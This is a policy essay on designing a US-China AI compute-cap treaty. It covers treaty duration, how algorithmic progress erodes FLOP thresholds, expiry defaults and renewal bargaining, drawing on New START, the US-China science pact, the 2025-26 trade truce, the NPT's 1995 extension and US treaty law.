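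Finke's model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed its members mainly to research. Binding limits followed two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Because AI moves much faster than ozone depletion, Finke would impose the limits at once and postpone only the agreement on conditions for relaxing them. The two countries would use the five years to agree on those conditions, not to meet them, so a successful first phase could lead to a much longer cap.

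One government could prevent the second phase. The organisation could only propose conditions, and a party that expected to gain from expiry could reject every proposal and then refuse the extension. Finke suggests that a subset of the signatories could approve the conditions if unanimity looked too unlikely. That might work among dozens of countries, but it can't help in a dispute between the United States and China, whose consent matters most.

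### MIRI's case for no end date

The MIRI draft has unlimited duration. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows how long it will take to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but think it might not be enough. Governments would also need years to deal with mass unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power. If these problems proved easier than expected, leaders could end an unlimited agreement early.

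The draft doesn't define when that should happen. Scher and colleagues suggest several possible conditions, including a years-long record of solving alignment problems, an expert consensus that the methods work on superintelligence, and strong controls against misuse. These are close to what Finke calls preparedness, and just as hard to define. If the parties can't agree on them, the cap continues under MIRI's plan unless a party uses its right to withdraw, whereas under Finke's plan it eventually ends.

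A review conference would meet every three years. Review conferences for the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention meet every five. Scher and colleagues chose a shorter interval because AI changes quickly, and say that even three years may be too long. Formal amendments would need consensus on an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could block attempts to weaken the agreement. The agreement's technical body could change the FLOP thresholds between conferences, subject to the council's veto.

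An earlier version, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, went further by letting the head of its agency change a threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless a 15-member council approved it, by majority vote if necessary. This would be fast enough for AI, but a majority could impose a tighter limit on Washington or Beijing against its will, and neither seems likely to accept that.

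Finke worries that governments may violate an agreement they can't leave. That is a fair objection to a permanent cap with no exit, but a weaker one to the MIRI draft, which allows withdrawal. Scher and colleagues also recognise that treaties of unlimited duration can fail, citing the INF Treaty, and don't claim that theirs would necessarily last as long as it was needed.

### How better algorithms wear down a fixed limit

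Negotiators have to choose length and threshold together, because better training methods loosen a fixed limit every year. If these methods cut the operations needed for an equally capable model by a factor of g each year, then after n years a run at the limit L does the work of a run of

L × gⁿ

with the methods available at the start. Researchers call this effective compute. At a rate of 3, a fixed limit allows 3⁵, or 243, times as much effective compute after five years. MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP would then permit models that would take about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP to train with the original methods.

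The figure of 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a study of 231 language models by the research organisation Epoch AI. It found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval: 5 to 14 months), which is a factor of 2.8 a year. Later estimates are mostly similar or higher. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated about 3 from the falling price of running open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about 4 in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which put many tests on a common scale, found rates higher than earlier work but broadly consistent with it.

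In February 2026 Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviewed the evidence and gave a best guess of about 10 a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate lies between 2 and 50. Anson Ho, who wrote it, acknowledged that this estimate is shaky, because companies rarely disclose how much compute they use and most estimates leave out much of the improvement that comes after a model's initial training. The next table compares three years (MIRI's review interval), five years (Finke's first phase) and seven years (Finke's first phase with its extension).

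| Yearly gain in efficiency | Effective compute after 3 years | After 5 years | After 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 times | 32 times | 128 times |
| 3 times | 27 times | 243 times | 2,187 times |
| 10 times | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | 10 million times |
| 50 times | 125,000 times | 310 million times | 780 billion times |

The bottom row is a calculation, not a forecast. Even a steady rate of 10 would imply things Ho finds hard to believe, such as a millionfold efficiency gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart.

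The rate of progress could well fall under a cap. Some innovations save more compute in larger training runs. Ho cites an experiment in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Part of the measured progress may therefore come from building bigger models, which a cap would stop. Another part comes from better data and from distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Distillation could still help a lot under a cap, because developers could keep using today's large models to train smaller ones, but it would do less to push capabilities beyond those of today's models.

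The highest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which measures how fast the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls. That is the right measure for estimating how soon developers could lawfully build an equivalent of a model that the cap was meant to rule out. DeepSeek-R1 took four times as much compute as MIRI's limit allows. Developers could match it within the limit after about 15 months if the compute needed fell by a factor of 3 each year, after seven months if it fell by a factor of 10, and after four months if it fell by a factor of 60.

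Scher and colleagues would deal with this by banning research that makes training more efficient. If the ban cut the yearly gain to a factor of 1.2, effective compute would grow by a factor of only 2.5 in five years and about 15 in fifteen. A cap with a fixed threshold and no end date would then be reasonable. But the ban would have to be very effective, and stop sudden breakthroughs as well as gradual progress. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Finke's proposal has no research ban, so training efficiency would improve at the full rate during its first phase.

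The parties could instead lower the threshold each year to cancel out the gains. At a rate of 3, the limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10^21 after five years. That is below the 10^22 FLOP that MIRI's draft lets anyone use for training without permission. Sixteen H100s, the most that anyone could keep outside a monitored facility, could finish a run at the lowered limit in about six days. Inspectors would then have to monitor much smaller groups of chips, and eventually perhaps ordinary computers. If the treaty also fixed the schedule in advance, assuming a rate of 3, and the true rate was 10, the limit would allow about 400 times as much effective compute as intended after five years.

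A limit on national chip stocks has the same problem. Counting in H100-equivalents accounts for faster chips but not for better algorithms. If both countries had the same algorithms, the balance between them would stay the same, but each could build more dangerous systems as the algorithms improved.

Negotiators can use the formula in reverse to choose a starting threshold. Suppose they could tolerate models equivalent to at most a 10^26 FLOP run with today's methods. At a rate of 3, a three-year cap could start at 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, while a five-year cap would have to start at 4 × 10^23, nine times lower. At a rate of 10, the five-year cap would have to start at 10^21, which would immediately stop nearly all serious model training.

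The rate is so uncertain that no single threshold is likely to stay suitable for five years. The agreement can last that long or longer, but it should require the parties to reconsider the threshold at least once a year, using test results from models trained under it.

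## Deciding what happens on the expiry date: the lesson of New START

If a compute cap has a fixed term, its drafters must also decide what happens if the term ends and the parties have not agreed on what comes next. This default rule can either let the limits lapse or continue them. New START's default was to let them lapse, and they did on February 5, 2026, even though Russia had offered to keep them for another year and President Trump had said the offer sounded like a good idea.

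### The limits and the term

Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed New START in April 2010. The Senate approved it that December by 71 votes to 26, and it took effect on February 5, 2011. Article II of the *New START Treaty* allowed each country at most:

- 1,550 warheads on deployed long-range missiles and bombers, with each bomber counting as one warhead however many it could carry;
- 700 deployed missiles and bombers;
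- 800 missile launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not.

The United States and Russia had seven years to meet New START's limits, so the limits bound them for only the last eight of the treaty's fifteen years.

The limit of 800 guarded against breakout. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that the limit stopped either side from keeping large numbers of spare launchers and bombers. The treaty did not count or track warheads once they came off their missiles, so each side could lawfully keep a large reserve in storage. Each side could make 18 short-notice inspections a year to check the other's deployed forces, and in some of them inspectors chose a missile and counted its warheads. The two countries also exchanged data and promised not to interfere with each other's monitoring satellites.

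Article XIV set a term of ten years. If either party raised the question of an extension, the two had to "jointly consider the matter" and could extend the treaty by up to five years. The article did not mention a second extension, and the Congressional Research Service's *Extension of New START Central Limits* (2026) concludes that the text allowed none.

### From extension to expiry

New START nearly ended at its first deadline, in February 2021. According to *The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists, the first Trump administration offered a short extension in late 2020 in return for a warhead freeze and new verification measures, and Russia refused. President Biden took office sixteen days before the deadline and agreed to the full five-year extension. The Russian foreign ministry and the US embassy in Moscow exchanged notes on January 26. A Russian law approving the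 extension took effect on February 3, two days before the treaty would have lapsed. The Senate had approved the extension clause with the rest of the treaty in 2010, so Biden did not need another vote.

Secretary of State Antony Blinken said the United States would use New START's five-year extension to seek limits on all of Russia's nuclear weapons and to reduce the dangers from China's growing arsenal (The Moscow Times, 2021). Neither effort produced an agreement. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and announced in February 2023 that it was suspending the treaty. According to *New START on the Brink* (Liang and Kimball, 2026), Putin would resume only if Washington stopped supporting Ukraine and if France and Britain joined arms control talks. The United States objected that the treaty contained no right to suspend it, then stopped sending its own data in response.

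Russia promised to keep observing the numerical limits, and seems to have mostly done so. The State Department thought Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024, but had high confidence that Russia had not exceeded the limits on a large scale.

On September 22, 2025, Putin offered to observe the treaty's limits for one more year if the United States did the same and took no steps to upset the existing balance. The offer did not include inspections or data exchanges. Washington never formally replied. In January Trump said, "If it expires, it expires." Negotiators meeting in Abu Dhabi in the last days before expiry reportedly discussed an informal six-month understanding (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). The Kremlin confirmed those discussions, but American officials did not. On the day of expiry, Trump wrote that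 the United States should instead seek a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty".

Nobody in Washington had to decide to end New START's limits. They would expire under the treaty's terms unless both governments agreed to extend them, and by 2026 those terms allowed no further extension.

### Ten months without limits

Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament on February 11 that Russia would respect the old limits for as long as the United States did. The United States made no matching promise. Thomas DiNanno, the senior State Department official for arms control, had already told a disarmament conference in Geneva that the United States had spare nuclear capacity it could use if the president ordered it. He said a new agreement should cover all Russian nuclear weapons, including the shorter-range ones that New START left out, and address China's growing stockpile.

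China refused the same day. It has more than 600 warheads, while Russia and the United States are each thought to have more than 5,000, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). Beijing says the two larger powers must cut first, and it could make the same argument about a compute cap for as long as China has fewer chips.

Moscow gave mixed signals about a successor treaty. In September the Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said talks should have begun "yesterday" because they would take a long time (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). On October 20 Peskov again called for dialogue, but later that day Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov told reporters that Russia saw no grounds for resuming it, according to RIA Novosti's *Рябков: Россия не видит предпосылок для диалога с США по вооружениям*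 (2026).

Trump, Xi and Putin discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on November 19. In a joint declaration, they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date, and they announced no plans for arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) points out that the three countries, with Britain and France, have had a formal nuclear dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament. In early December, the United States was still not negotiating arms control with either Russia or China.

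It is unclear whether the United States or Russia has put extra warheads on its missiles since New START expired in February. The data exchanges that could have shown this stopped in 2023. When the treaty expired, the Federation of American Scientists estimated how many warheads each side could add.

| Where the warheads would go | United States could add | Russia could add | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
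| Land-based missiles | Up to 400 | About 400 | Several years to refill 50 empty US silos |
| Submarines | 400–500 in practice | 200–300, perhaps more later | Many months for the US |
| Bombers | Up to 800 | Hundreds | Days or weeks for weapons already at US bases |

If both countries added as many warheads as they could, their deployed arsenals would nearly double. The federation considers that highly unlikely, partly because fully loaded submarines would give commanders fewer options.

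### What expiry changed

Most of the visible nuclear activity since New START expired in February has older causes. The US Air Force launched an unarmed Minuteman III missile two days before the Shenzhen summit, but it had scheduled the test years earlier (Cook, 2026, *US tests nuclear-capable missile before Trump, Xi, Putin summit*). The Air Force may also buy land for 120 new missile silos (Hadley, 2026, *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos*). Those silos would hold the Sentinel, which was under development as a replacement for the fifty-year-old Minuteman long before New START expired. China's build-up also began while the treaty was in force, as did Russia's work on weapons the treaty didn't cover.

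American submarines will carry fewer missiles in future, with or without a treaty. The Navy plans to replace its 14 Ohio-class submarines, which have 20 working launch tubes each, with 12 submarines that have 16 each, according to *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries* (Howard, 2026). The total number of tubes will fall from 280 to 192.

New START's expiry removed the legal limits and the ban on interfering with monitoring satellites, but some older arrangements survived because they did not depend on the treaty. Ryabkov said in June that understandings on missile launches and large exercises remained in place and that Russia would not dismantle them (Kunitsyna 2026, *Рябков заявил о сохранении элементов стратегической стабильности с США*). The drafters of a compute cap could protect its incident channel in the same way, by putting it in a separate agreement.

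New START's end date had its clearest effect before the treaty expired. To comply with the treaty, the Navy had disabled four launch tubes on each Ohio submarine. In July 2025, Congress provided $62 million to reopen them after March 1, 2026, less than four weeks after the treaty would end. This was lawful preparation of the kind Finke expects from AI developers. Congress acted two months before Putin's offer, so part of the American government was planning for expiry before anyone had proposed to soften it. The work is slow, however, and Howard was still counting 20 usable tubes per submarine in October.

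### The American debate over one more year

Opponents of Putin's offer relied most on the prospect of two nuclear peers. When negotiators set the limits in 2010, a force large enough to deter Russia was also large enough to deal with China. In *Is extending the New START limits in the US national security interest?*, Weaver (2025) argues that this is ceasing to be true, citing a Pentagon projection of about 1,500 Chinese warheads by 2035. To keep deterring both countries at once in the way it does now, the United States will eventually need more than 1,550 deployed warheads. Weaver thinks the decision cannot wait because expansion takes years.

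Russia's record was the other main objection. The United States has found Russia in violation of nine arms control agreements or commitments since Putin became president, including New START. Weaver argues that accepting limits without inspections would have rewarded Russia for suspending the treaty and encouraged more cheating. The old limits also did not cover two new Russian weapons that can reach the United States, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear torpedo. In remarks quoted by the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that people who blamed Washington for a new arms race were ignoring Russia's conduct since 2023. Some opponents also feared that one renewal would lead everyone to expect another.

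Supporters replied that another year would let Washington decide how to respond to China without also worrying about new Russian warheads. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, told senators that Russia could quickly pull ahead in loading warheads if the United States ignored the offer and began to expand its forces. The Quincy Institute favoured an informal deal between the two presidents as a stopgap until a formal treaty. Weaver accepts several of the benefits, including some reassurance for allies and less reason for China to build faster.

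On balance, the supporters had the better case for a single year. The Chinese arsenal that worries Weaver is mostly a problem of the 2030s, and the United States could have kept preparing its own expansion in the meantime. US intelligence agencies had also detected, without any inspections, that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit in 2024. The case would have weakened with each further year because knowledge of Russian forces goes out of date, as Gottemoeller herself had warned in 2010. Putin's condition about the existing balance was also vague enough for Moscow to object to almost any American preparation.

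If a country outside a compute cap began to catch up, either government could revive the two-peer argument, saying that a limit designed for two rivals left it exposed to a third. It could then refuse to renew the cap even if the other side had complied fully.

### Which default suits whom

If limits lapse by default, either government can end them by doing nothing, but if they continue by default, a government that wants out has to announce its withdrawal and wait out a notice period. If New START had continued by default, the limits would have stayed in force while the United States said nothing. Trump could still have withdrawn on three months' notice, so the rule would not have stopped a president determined to leave. The default matters more when a government is divided, distracted or reluctant to take the blame for ending the limits. The Trump administration in the winter of 2025–26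 looks like such a case, because the president had praised the offer while officials wanted a different treaty.

Ending a compute cap early benefits the country that expects to build faster without it, and the default rule for the expiry date determines how easily that country can end it.

| What the text provides for the expiry date | Position if the two governments agree on nothing | Who gains |
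|---|---|---|
| The limits lapse | Either government can end the cap by doing nothing | The faster builder |
| The limits continue until a party gives notice | The faster builder must leave openly and wait | The slower builder |
| The limits continue for a bridging period, then lapse | The cap ends some months later, on a date both know | The slower builder, and the side that has prepared less |
| The limits lapse, but both promise informally to observe them | Either side can stop without notice, and nobody inspects | The side whose data centres are harder to monitor |

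Suppose again that the United States has 10 units of compute and China has 4, and that China has prepared to add 9 a year while American companies need a year to restart. If the limits lapse unexpectedly, China overtakes the United States after eight months. If China must instead give a year's notice of withdrawal, American companies can use that year to order chips and sign power contracts. They can then build from the first day after the limits end, and China needs twelve months from that day to overtake. The notice requirement therefore delays China's overtaking by 16 months, the year of notice plus four more. If the United States builds faster, adding 6 units a year while China adds 5, it gives up one unit of additional lead for each year the notice requirement keeps the cap in place.

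A government that wants a short cap should therefore want the limits to lapse on the expiry date, and one that wants a long cap should want them to continue. If the ceilings were equal, Beijing might change its mind once China had caught up.

An informal promise would probably suit Beijing better than Washington. American companies announce large data centres to investors and argue about them in public with local residents, so China could learn a good deal without inspectors. The United States would find it harder to learn as much about China.

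### Extensions, inspections and a bridging period

New START allowed only one extension, and in 2021 the United States and Russia used all five years of it at once. By late 2025 they had no lawful way to extend the treaty again, even by a few months. They could only make an informal promise or negotiate a new treaty, which would need approval from two-thirds of the Senate. A compute cap could instead allow any number of short extensions, each made by an exchange of notes, as the 2021 extension was.

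New START gives little support to the argument that a firm final date pushes negotiators to finish a successor. Its five-year extension produced no successor, although Russia was at war in Ukraine for most of that time. Allowing repeated extensions of a compute cap would also avoid a known end date, which could weaken each side's reason to comply as it approached.

Inspections need their own provision because they can end while limits remain in force. New START's inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, its data exchanges stopped in 2023, and its limits ended in 2026. Earlier, START I's inspections ended when the treaty expired in December 2009. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 still limited deployed warheads but contained no verification measures, so the two countries had limits without inspections for fourteen months. General Kevin Chilton, who commanded American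 nuclear forces, told Congress in 2010 that without New START the United States would have "no insight into what they're doing".

Governments cannot easily fix this gap afterwards, because inspectors working in a foreign country need legal immunity, which in practice takes a formal treaty. Data exchanges do not need a treaty. If the drafters of a compute cap want inspections to continue during any extra period, and perhaps for longer than the limits, they have to write this into the original text.

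Putin's offer of a year and the six months reportedly discussed in Abu Dhabi were both attempts to improvise a bridging period, which keeps the limits in place while the parties negotiate. A treaty can include one from the start, for example through a clause that continues the limits, data exchanges and inspections for twelve months if the parties have not agreed on a successor by the expiry date.

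A bridge that always applies just makes the term longer. Both governments would count on the extra year from the day they signed, and the incentive to cheat near the end would arrive twelve months later. The clause is more useful if the bridge begins only when a party formally declines to renew, because the other side then learns that the cap is ending while the limits still bind. The bridge also has to be a realistic length. New START took nearly a year to negotiate and another ten months to come into force, so six months might be enough to finish a treaty that was almost ready, but twelve would not be enough to negotiate a new one and bring it into force.

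### Stored warheads and working chips

The first ten months after New START expired brought no announced surge of warheads, but a compute cap could end very differently. A country gives up no income by leaving warheads in storage. Under a limit on training runs, companies would use their chips every day to serve customers and could switch them to a larger training run as soon as the limit lapsed, so a country's entire commercial stock would in effect be its reserve. Exceeding the old limit could take only weeks, while the US Navy would need many months to load extra warheads on its submarines.

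Missiles and AI compute also have different owners. Lavrov could promise that Russia would respect the old warhead limits because the Russian state controls the missiles. An American president who made the same promise about compute would need legal authority to restrain private companies that stood to make money by exceeding the limits. If Congress wrote the domestic law so that it ended with the treaty, the president would lose that authority on the expiry date, just when an informal promise depended on it. The domestic law should therefore last at least as long as any bridging period.

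A few hundred more warheads would also change little between countries that can already destroy each other. Senator Lamar Alexander said in 2010 that New START left the United States with enough warheads "to blow any attacker to Kingdom Come". Nobody can say with confidence that extra AI compute would matter as little, so being unprepared on the expiry date could do much more harm.

A compute cap is harder to extend unchanged than a warhead limit. A limit of 1,550 warheads meant much the same in 2026 as in 2018, so Putin could offer to keep it for another year. Over the same year, a fixed limit on training compute would allow more capable models as training methods improved. If a compute cap continues by default after its expiry date, the procedure for revising its threshold needs to continue too.

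With that procedure in place, the safer default is for a limit on training runs to continue until a party gives notice. If the limit instead expired unless both governments renewed it, either one could free a whole industry's chips at once by not responding. A government that expects to build faster than the other would resist automatic continuation. The fallback would be to keep the limit in force for a year after either side declines to renew, with inspections throughout.

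## Setting the terms of renewal

A rule that keeps the cap in force for a year after either side declines to renew works only if the treaty defines renewal. The drafters would have to settle who decides, how many must agree, when they decide, what evidence they use, and whether they may change the terms.

### Who decides, and when

In a two-party treaty, both governments must agree to renew unless the text makes continuation the default. A larger coalition could let a majority decide for everyone, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) did for its one extension decision. Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to accept being outvoted on a limit this important, so the realistic rule is a majority that includes both, which gives each a veto, as in a two-party treaty.

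START I required the parties to meet about an extension at least a year before the treaty expired. New START had no such deadline, and the two governments exchanged notes only ten days before it was due to expire. A compute cap needs a year's notice, because American companies might take that long to restart. A deadline twelve months before expiry gives the same warning as a bridging year after it. Deciding much earlier would force governments to rely on old evidence. If training methods improved tenfold a year, a decision made two years ahead would not account for a hundredfold gain.

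The American electoral calendar matters too. If a term lasts four or eight years and starts in the second year of a presidency, it will always end in the second year of one. Five-year terms end at a different point in the electoral cycle each time, so one will eventually expire during a handover.

Renewal could be a yes-or-no decision on the existing text, or it could reopen the terms. Reopening them lets the parties correct mistakes, but it also puts everything in the treaty up for bargaining again. Under a compute cap, the parties could separate the two by leaving the thresholds to their yearly revision and, at the end of the term, deciding only whether to continue the treaty.

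### A veto that one side can sell

When renewal needs both governments, the one that gains from expiry can demand compensation for agreeing to renew. Suppose another five-year term would be worth 6 units to the slower builder and leave the faster builder 2 units worse off. If the slower builder gave the faster one between 2 and 6 units in compensation, both would be better off than if the cap ended. Splitting the difference would set the compensation at 4. If the term were worth only 1 unit to the slower builder, no amount would satisfy both and the cap would end.

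Making continuation the default only modestly reduces what the faster builder can demand for staying, because it can still threaten to leave. With a year's notice, leaving frees it from the cap for four of the five years instead of all five. If the gains and losses are spread evenly over those five years, the amount it can demand falls by a fifth, from 4 to 3.2.

Short extensions divide the sale into instalments. Ten six-month extensions at 0.4 each would still total 4 if nothing changes. The buyer benefits by paying only for restraint already promised for the next few months. But the seller can raise the price whenever its position improves, and developers get ten expiry dates to prepare for.

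Neither side knows what renewal is worth to the other, so both will exaggerate. If the faster builder claims that it would lose 7 units of value from another term when it would actually lose 2, the slower builder may conclude that no deal is possible. The cap could then lapse even though both governments would have accepted compensation of 4.

The kind of concession Washington offers for renewal also matters. Beijing would probably ask for licences to buy American chips. Under a limit on training runs alone, those chips would add to the Chinese stock and strengthen China's position at the next renewal. In the earlier example in which China overtakes three years after expiry, one extra unit of imported chips would shorten the wait to two and a half years. China could then demand more for the next renewal, so Washington should instead offer tariff relief or another concession unrelated to compute.

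### The science agreement: a smaller deal each time it is hard to renew

The United States and China signed their Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement in 1979, soon after they established diplomatic relations. It gave researchers a legal framework for joint projects in fields such as agriculture, energy and atmospheric science. The two governments routinely renewed it every five years, including in 2018 under President Trump.

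By August 2023, renewal of the US–China science pact was no longer routine. *Seminal US-China science pact renewed for 5 years with 'guardrails'* (Han and Razdan) describes two six-month extensions, one that month and another in February 2024. On December 13, 2024, the two governments signed a five-year renewal with new provisions on researchers' safety, data sharing and disputes. According to *Sino-U.S. Tech Pact Renewed* (Lan, 2024), it covers basic research on subjects such as climate, geology and influenza but excludes AI, semiconductors and quantum computing.

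The short extensions gave Washington time to demand changes without ending the agreement. Many American politicians would have been content to let it lapse, while Lan, writing in a Chinese state magazine, warned that termination would have halted many projects. This put Washington in a strong position, and Beijing accepted a narrower agreement rather than none. The outcome fits the idea of a veto for sale, though what Washington got in return was a change to the agreement itself. The same could happen to a compute cap if its terms were open to renegotiation at renewal. The government less worried about expiry could get inspections or whole categories of chips removed, and the weakened cap might still be called a renewal.

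The second extension expired in August 2024, three and a half months before the signing, and the parties backdated the new term to August 27 to cover the gap. Backdating does no harm to an agreement on earthquake data, but it can't repair a gap in a compute cap, because nobody can undo a training run. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running for those 108 days could complete about 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP, more than 400 times MIRI's proposed limit for a single run.

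The renewal also came 38 days before a change of president. Fourteen Republican members of Congress asked the Biden administration to wait, calling the renewal "a clear attempt to tie the hands of the incoming administration", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. and China renew science and tech pact*. Deborah Seligsohn, who studies scientific relations between the two countries, doubted the agreement would have been renewed after the handover. She thought the Biden administration had added some of the safeguards to make the agreement acceptable to the next one.

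### The trade truce: two months at a time

The trade truce has a much shorter history and many more deadlines. In 2025 the two countries raised tariffs on each other's goods above 100%, then paused most of the increases for 90 days in May and another 90 in August. Trump and Xi agreed to a one-year truce in South Korea that autumn. The United States cut a tariff it had imposed over the fentanyl trade from 20% to 10%, and China promised to buy American farm goods.

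The truce was due to end on November 10, 2026. On September 21, Sputnik's *媒体：美中未能就延长贸易协议达成一致* (2026) relayed reports that negotiators had failed to agree on an extension. Two days later, with Xi about to begin the state visit, Bessent announced a two-month extension to January 10, 2027. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026), he wanted to see whether the two sides could do "a bigger deal as opposed to just a series of smaller things", but did not commit to finishing it by that date.

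The Washington summit did produce smaller agreements. The two governments agreed to discuss tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods and to set up a working group on agriculture, and China promised to import American coal in 2027 and 2028. The coal amounts to about 2% of China's yearly imports, according to The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026).

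China put its side of the extension into effect only on November 9, the day before the truce would have ended. According to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026), it continued to suspend a 24% tariff on American goods, special port fees, measures against 27 American companies and some export controls on critical minerals. American courts had struck down the emergency tariffs on which the truce was partly based, and Washington planned to replace them under another law. China warned that it might adjust its own tariffs in response.

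Since then the talks have moved slowly. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that a new Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on November 13. China's account of the Shenzhen meeting six days later did not mention the truce. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) predicted that the next extension would wait for the G20 summit in Miami, less than a month before the new deadline. China was on course to buy the soybeans it had promised for 2026, but had made only a fraction of its other promised farm purchases. Its rare-earth shipments were still far below their level before the trade war escalated.

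Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, said delivery was slow because China had learned to carry out its promises "step by step", which leaves it something to withhold if Washington becomes tougher. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese scholar, thought Beijing simply wanted to keep talking. Short extensions suit both tactics. They gave Bessent a chance to press for a bigger deal, but after three summits in 2026 the main result was more time on roughly the same terms. The Beijing consultant Even Pay called that a significant step after the American midterm elections and the Nvidia scandal, and it did prevent another tariff war.

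The science and trade talks both suggest that a short extension helps the side that is more comfortable with the outcome if talks fail. In the science talks this was Washington, which could accept expiry. In the trade talks it seems to be Beijing, which likes the truce as it is and can draw out each purchase it has promised.

A compute cap renewed every two months would also get drawn into trade talks over soybeans and rare earths, because leaders who meet to save one agreement bargain over the others too. If a tariff truce lapses by accident, officials can restore it the following week and refund the duties, but if a compute cap lapsed for a week, companies that had been waiting for this might train a new model before it was restored. Renewals should therefore normally last several years, with short extensions available for finishing a text that is nearly ready.

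### The Non-Proliferation Treaty: one sale, made in 1995

The NPT came into force in 1970. It let five countries, including the United States and China, keep nuclear weapons and required all other members to do without them. In return, the five promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Several governments, including West Germany and Italy, had resisted a permanent treaty, so the text provided for a conference after 25 years. A majority of members would then either make the treaty permanent or extend it for one or more fixed periods, but they could not choose to let it lapse.

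The conference met in New York in April and May 1995, when the NPT had 178 members. The nuclear powers wanted to make the treaty permanent. Indonesia, Iran and nine others proposed a series of 25-year periods, which would have brought another decision in 2020. Canada gathered 111 sponsors for an indefinite extension, well over the 90 needed. The conference's president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, still wanted to avoid a divisive vote, and South Africa proposed commitments to accompany the extension. The members adopted the extension and the commitments together without a vote.

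States without nuclear weapons received a stronger review process and a list of disarmament objectives. Arab states also obtained a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. These were political commitments, unlike the extension, which was legally binding. Their record is poor:

- Negotiators finished a treaty banning nuclear tests in 1996, as promised, but it has never come into force.
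- Negotiations to ban the production of material for nuclear weapons have never got properly under way.
- A conference on the Middle East zone, planned for 2012, did not take place. Egypt walked out of an NPT meeting in protest the next year.

Malaysia and other critics warned in 1995 that permanence would give away the main leverage held by states without nuclear weapons. Once the treaty could no longer expire, the five nuclear powers had less reason to keep the promises they had made in return. The broken commitments support this complaint, but the leverage may never have been very strong. Most of these states wanted the treaty to survive because it also kept their neighbours from acquiring nuclear weapons, so threatening to weaken it would have endangered them too. The American and Russian arsenals also shrank by well over half after 1995, although mostly through the two countries' own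 treaties and decisions.

If a compute cap froze unequal stocks, China would be in the position of the states without nuclear weapons, and Washington would be asking for permanence. The 1995 extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty would give Beijing good reason to want its compensation in the binding text, for instance as a ceiling that rises on set dates, before it agreed to remove the end date. Washington would benefit too, because China could still withdraw if it felt cheated.

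### Renewal under American and Chinese law

Under the US Constitution, the president needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present to make a treaty, so 34 can block it if all 100 vote. Once the Senate has approved a treaty containing an extension clause, the president can extend the treaty under that clause without another Senate vote, as Biden did with New START in 2021. An extension beyond what the clause allows is a new commitment and normally needs the Senate's consent. A substantive change to the limits normally does too, unless the approved text lets a joint body make it. Senators who want a vote on each extension could make that a condition of their consent.

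The United States also makes many international agreements without using the treaty procedure.

| Form | Who approves it in the US | Who renews it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president and two-thirds of the Senate | The president, within the limits of an extension clause | New START |
| Agreement approved by Congress | The president and a majority of both houses | The president if the law allows it, otherwise Congress | SALT I Interim Agreement |
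| Executive agreement | The president | The president | The 1979 science agreement |
| Political commitment | The president, with no legal duty to the other country | The president | US and Soviet statements after SALT I expired |

An executive agreement is the easiest binding form to renew and also the easiest to reverse. The fourteen members of Congress who opposed the science agreement could only write a letter. President Obama joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016 without a Senate vote, and his successors have since reversed course three times: Trump took the United States out, Biden rejoined on his first day in office, and Trump ordered a second exit on the first day of his second term.

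A political commitment can last longer than its legal status suggests. When SALT I expired in 1977, Washington and Moscow each announced that they would keep to its limits while they negotiated a successor. The United States broadly followed that policy until President Reagan abandoned it in 1986. The commitment lasted because both governments still found it useful. A treaty gives more protection against neglect, but a hostile president can still leave it, as George W. Bush left the ABM Treaty in 2002 without asking the Senate.

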